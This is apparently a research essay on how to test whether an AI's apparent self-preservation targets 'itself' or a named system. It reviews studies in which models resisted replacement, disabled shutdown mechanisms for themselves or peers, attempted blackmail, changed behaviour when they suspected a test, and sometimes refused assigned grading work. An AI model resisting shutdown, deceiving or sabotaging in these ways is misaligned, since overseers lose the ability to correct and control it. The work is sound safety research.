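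The same researchers also ran the blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5. When the model read that an executive planned to shut it down, "threat" and "survival" became active; "fake" and "fictional" had already appeared. The model didn't attempt blackmail, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the words connected with a staged situation, so its suspicion that it was being tested had affected its behaviour. They did not suppress "survival" in this experiment, and the label doesn't show whose survival it refers to, or whether the model wanted that survival or had only recognised the story's subject.

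## How could one test whether a goal is about "me" or about a named system?

When "survival" became active in Claude, the word left open whose survival it concerned. Behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Suppose agent-7 disables a script that would have shut it down. At least four goals could explain this:

- that I keep running
- that agent-7 keeps running
- that some system of my kind keeps running
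- that the work gets done

If no other system of agent-7's kind is running, and nothing else can finish its work, all four goals call for preventing the shutdown. To tell the goals apart, testers need situations where the goals call for different actions.

### Separating the four goals

In this table, "resists" means that the goal gives the system a reason to prevent the shutdown, and "accepts" means that it doesn't.

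| What the operators do | "That I keep running" | "That agent-7 keeps running" | "That some system of my kind keeps running" | "That the work gets done" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename: they call the system agent-9, give the name "agent-7" to a different kind of program, and plan to stop agent-9 | resists | accepts | resists | resists |
| Copy: they start an exact copy, agent-8, that can do the work, and plan to stop agent-7 | resists | resists | accepts | accepts |
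| Move: they plan to stop the system on this server and continue its conversation on another, under the same name | depends on what "I" refers to | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Replace: they give the work to a different kind of system and plan to stop agent-7 | resists | resists | resists | accepts |
| False identity: with the copy running, they tell agent-7 that it is agent-8, and plan to stop agent-8 | resists | accepts | accepts | accepts |
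| False identity again, but they plan to stop agent-7 | accepts | resists | accepts | accepts |

Renaming may not distinguish the two goals. The prediction for the second goal assumes that "agent-7" means whatever has that name at the time, but names don't usually work this way. If Castor and Pollux exchanged names, a friend of Castor's would still care about the same twin. A system with the second goal might also keep protecting the original agent-7 under its new name, and so behave exactly as if it had the first goal.

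Giving the system a false identity avoids this problem because each name stays with the same system. Lewis's centred worlds already implied that a goal about "me" and a goal about a named system could concern different systems when a system is wrong about which one it is. The move test is useful for finding out what a system takes "I" to mean. A system that resists a move probably takes "I" to mean the running process, and one that accepts it may take "I" to mean the assistant in the conversation.

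### How many trials?

Suppose agent-7 and agent-8 can both do the work. Testers tell agent-7 that it is agent-8, then say that only one of the two can keep running and ask it to choose. In this invented example, agent-7 believes the lie in 70 per cent of trials, and when its goal favours one system, it chooses that system 90 per cent of the time. Its chance of choosing agent-8 is then:

"that I keep running": 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

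"that agent-7 keeps running": 0.1

either of the other goals: 0.5

The first line has two parts because agent-7 sometimes sees through the lie, and then usually chooses agent-7.

Seven trials would separate the first two goals fairly well. If testers conclude that the goal is first-personal when agent-7 chooses agent-8 at least three times, they will be wrong about 5 per cent of the time if it has the first goal and 3 per cent if it has the second. It takes many more trials to separate a first-person goal from having no preference between the systems. To keep both kinds of error near 5 per cent, testers need roughly

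n = (1.645 × (√(0.66 × 0.34) + √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.66 − 0.5))² ≈ 100

The trials should also differ in wording, since running one prompt a hundred times reveals little about any other prompt. Testers have to measure separately how often agent-7 believes the lie, perhaps by asking it to open its own log. If it never believed the lie, a first-person goal would produce the same choices as a goal about agent-7.

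Some false identities are easier for a model to maintain than others. The essay *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* (2026) points out that a model posing as John F. Kennedy could work out that it isn't him, because it knows nearly every programming language. Two copies of one model differ much less, so a copy called agent-7 would have little evidence that it isn't agent-8.

### Telling a model that it is its rival

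Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, used false identities to study what models favour, but not what they try to keep running. They had noticed that GPT-4o could not correctly identify itself when used through OpenAI's API. They gave it a list of good and bad words and asked it to write "GPT" or "Gemini" after each one. Putting "GPT" after a good word or "Gemini" after a bad one counted as favouring GPT.

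Without an assigned identity, GPT-4o favoured GPT on 53 per cent of the words, which is close to chance. The figure rose to 94 per cent when the researchers told the model that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2 per cent when they told it that it was Gemini. Each figure is an average over 240 runs. Models also favoured "Kingo", a system that doesn't exist, after the researchers told them that they were Kingo, which an attachment to familiar names can't explain.

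The effect extended to advice. GPT-4o rated a security product out of seven. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave 5.74 if the product used GPT and 5.62 if the product used Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave 5.60 and 5.88 respectively. One exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which still favoured Gemini on 56 per cent of the words when told it was ChatGPT.

These results are strong evidence against a fixed preference for a named system, at least in GPT-4o. But favouring "me" in a word list is very different from acting to keep oneself running.

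Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) came closer to that question in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with a candidate that scored up to five percentage points higher on standard tests. Each model considered 1,000 such decisions twice, once as the current system and once as the candidate, with the same scores both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of decisions in which the model recommended against the replacement as the current system but recommended it as the candidate.

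The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of xAI's Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. A system that only wanted the work done well should make the same recommendation in both roles. So should a system that wanted a particular system to run, regardless of which system it was itself.

The models might have argued for whichever side the prompt put them on. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues also had the models decide as outsiders. The models mostly made the same decisions as candidates that they made as outsiders, but those with the highest rates often decided differently when they were the current system. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from resistance to replacement, which a general habit of arguing for the assigned side doesn't explain well.

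Some results fit a goal about "my kind" better. When the candidate was described as a fine-tuned version of the current system, the rate fell from 77 to 68 per cent for Qwen3-30B and from 33 to 17 per cent for the version that reasons before answering, although the 33 per cent figure varied a lot between runs. In a test with real names and scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement in 89 per cent of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. A first-person goal would also fit the Gemini result if "me" includes Gemini's successors.

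In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including models with lower scores. Its low self-preservation rate may therefore reflect deference more than a careful comparison of the systems.

### What the model takes "I" to include

*The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit et al., 2026) lists six things an AI's "I" might refer to: the weights, a character, one conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, a series of successive models, or all the copies running at once. The paper reports that telling a model to adopt one of these identities can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

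A first-person goal would explain this well. Suppose a model wants to continue. Replacing its weights threatens that goal if the model is its weights, but is more like growing older if the model is the whole series. The goal is the same in both cases, but different outcomes satisfy it, as in Turner's functions from individuals to propositions.

*The Artificial Self* also warns that a model's description of its own nature can shift to match the assumptions of the person it is talking to, even in a conversation about something else. A tester who asks about survival may therefore partly create the self-image that the test was supposed to measure.

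Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, changed models' identities through training. They wrote 1,200 short dialogues for each of five identities: the weights, the running process (the "instance"), the model family, the goal and the preferences. The dialogues state what "I" refers to and when it would end, but express no wishes. They trained five open models on each identity, then asked the 25 resulting variants to approve or reject various changes.

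Training the models to identify with any one of these five things made them more likely to reject its loss. The increase was 52 percentage points for the running process, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for the preferences and 8 for the goal. The models became less likely to reject the other losses in 14 of 20 comparisons, so the training had not made them more resistant to loss in general.

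Hao and Ho also ran a version of the copy test. They asked whether an identical deployment elsewhere was "me", and whether the model would approve its own shutdown if that copy, or an unrelated system, took over its work. These are averages over the five models, in per cent:

| Trained identity | Says the copy is "me" | Approves if the copy takes over | Approves if an unrelated system takes over |
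|---|---|---|---|
| None | under 1 | 47 | 58 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 |
| Family | 39 | 74 | 28 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 |
| Running process | 0 | 11 | 5 |

A model that identifies with its weights mostly accepts being shut down if the same weights are running elsewhere, while one that identifies with the running process does not. The training data contained neither attitude.

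The results still don't distinguish a first-person goal from a goal about a named thing. A model trained to say that it is its weights might want to continue and believe that it is those weights, or it might just want those weights to exist. Both goals predict every figure in the weights row, because the training made "I" and the weights go together, as "me" and "agent-7" do in agent-7's ordinary work. Falsely telling such a model that its weights were a different file would help to distinguish the two goals.

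The experiment is also limited because the models only chose between options in hypothetical scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each variant just once. These limits also apply to their finding that variants with the family, goal or preferences identity chose to train a successor as their own continuation 43 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the original models.

### Models that protect other models

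A first-person goal gives us no reason to expect a model to protect another model. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so at least some of the time without being told to. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the design, in which a model at a fictional company had to grade another model's work or manage the files containing its weights, and doing the job properly would get the other model shut down. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical.

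None of the four goals in the table explains this. Even the goal that some system of my kind keeps running gives the model no reason to save the peer, because the model itself is already running. We would need another goal, such as that this partner keeps running or that no AI system comes to harm.

Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials involving a peer, but in only 1 per cent of trials without one. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning included the concern that its own shutdown would leave the peer without a partner. So a model might prevent its own shutdown for another system's sake, like Ball's host who eats to feed a parasite. A model with only that motive should stop resisting shutdown if the peer were safe elsewhere and no longer needed a partner.

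### Role-play, obedience and confusion

Sometimes the prompt may be responsible. Kahn reports that researchers at Google DeepMind attributed earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the assigned goal. Without such language, these behaviours almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the research on models protecting each other, told Kahn that her prompts contained no such language. Her team doesn't know why the models did this, and considers role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive as possible explanations.

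Apparent self-preservation may also come from confusion about the task. Migliarini and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Schlatter and others that reported agents resisting shutdown, and a reply from Rajamanoharan and Nanda that conflicting instructions might have caused it. An agent told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown may misjudge which instruction takes priority. Testers can check this by stating which comes first. When Migliarini and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to accept replacement, its self-preservation rate fell from 77 to 32 per cent, and the reasoning version's rate fell from 33 to 3 per cent. A clear instruction therefore removed much of the resistance, though not all of it in the version without reasoning.

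Role-play is harder to rule out. A model playing a threatened AI would protect whichever system the prompt told it to be, so it would behave like a model with a first-person goal in every row of the table, however many trials testers ran. Lehr and colleagues tried to exclude role-play by telling models to be neutral, and the preferences barely changed. But a model playing Gemini could also play a Gemini that falsely claims to be neutral. Their better evidence is that models with no assigned identity still strongly favoured "me" over "not me", although even then they may have been playing their usual assistant character.

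Philosophers disagree about whether that counts as role-play. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* recounts a debate in which Chalmers argued that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than merely playing it, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked why a model writing Kennedy's lines wouldn't then realize Kennedy. Dung and Thormann (2026) are looking for evidence that could distinguish role-play from genuine agency.

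This dispute about role-play may matter less than it seems to for the question of first-person content. Unlike an actor's killings in Hamlet, a model's actions while playing a threatened AI can have real effects, such as disabling a script. If the model disables the script because it takes the threatened system to be itself, the state guiding it works as a first-person goal while the role-play lasts. The goal would still be first-personal, though role-play would make it less stable and perhaps less the model's own.

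### Changing the target from inside

Behavioural tests can show which system an agent protects, but not which internal states are responsible, and a dictionary would have to label those states. To look for them, testers could tell agent-7 that it is agent-7 in one run and that it is agent-8 in another, giving it the same choice between the two systems each time. They would list the features whose strengths differ between the runs, then repeat the second run with those features set to their strengths from the first.

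The edit changes which system agent-7 takes itself to be. If its goal is first-personal, it should therefore switch from protecting agent-8 to protecting agent-7. If its goal is about agent-7 by name, it was already protecting agent-7, and the edit should not change which system it protects. Changing random features would serve as a control, as with the self-index edits.

This comparison finds the features for the belief about identity, but not those for the goal. A first-person goal should be the same in both conditions even though the protected system changes, so its features should be among those that don't differ. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* similarly guesses that if a man came to believe he was Jesus, his brain would probably use much the same representations as before and change only what its "Self" pointer refers to.

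To find the goal, testers could remove features that are active only when a shutdown is at stake. If removing one set of features ended the protection of agent-7 in the first condition and of agent-8 in the second, the same state probably caused both. They would also need to check that agent-7 could still report the planned shutdown correctly, since an agent that no longer understands the threat won't respond to it.

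Existing interventions on shutdown behaviour have a simpler aim. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an intervention meant to shift a small model's answers from KEEP towards STOP in invented scenarios, without changing its answers on other subjects. The paper cautions that a KEEP answer doesn't demonstrate a goal of self-preservation. Even if it did, testers couldn't tell whom the goal was about without giving the model a choice of systems to protect.

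Internal measurements might also show whether a model believes a false identity or only speaks as if it did. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, raise this question about a model that plays Darwin in 1882 and denies knowing about DNA. Testers could ask the same question about the statement "I am agent-8".

### A pair of models with known goals

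In all these tests, nobody knows the model's goal beforehand, so nobody can check the answer. The strongest design is a proposal to remove this problem by training two models with known goals and asking people to distinguish the models by their dictionaries.

1. Researchers take two copies of one model. They train the first to keep itself running and the second to keep agent-7 running. In half the training scenarios the model is agent-7, so both copies learn the same actions. In the other half it is some other system, and the right actions differ.
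2. Both copies see the same scenarios, with the same number of mentions of "I" and "agent-7". Otherwise readers could identify the second model just from how often its "agent-7" feature is active.
3. The researchers check with new names and situations that each model has the intended goal.
4. They build a dictionary for each model with the same method, and a labeller who doesn't know which model is which writes the labels.
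5. Readers receive only the labels and their strengths on new prompts, including some where the model isn't agent-7. They have to say which model has the first-person goal.

The test needs more than one pair, because a reader who guesses will get a single pair right half the time. With ten separately trained pairs, the chance of guessing at least nine correctly is (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰, or about 1 per cent.

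A second group of readers should get the same dictionaries and also be allowed to intervene on the features. If both groups succeeded, the labels would be enough to distinguish these two goals. If only the second group succeeded, the goals could be told apart by how the models use their features, but not by the labels. If both failed, the dictionaries might have missed the relevant features, so a third group working with the raw activations would also be useful.

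Hao and Ho trained models with known identities, which is part of what such a test requires. However, they installed beliefs about what "I" refers to rather than goals, and they measured the models' choices rather than their features. They plan to release their trained models and dialogues, so other researchers could build dictionaries for the models and test whether readers of those dictionaries can tell a model that identifies with its weights from one that identifies with its running process.
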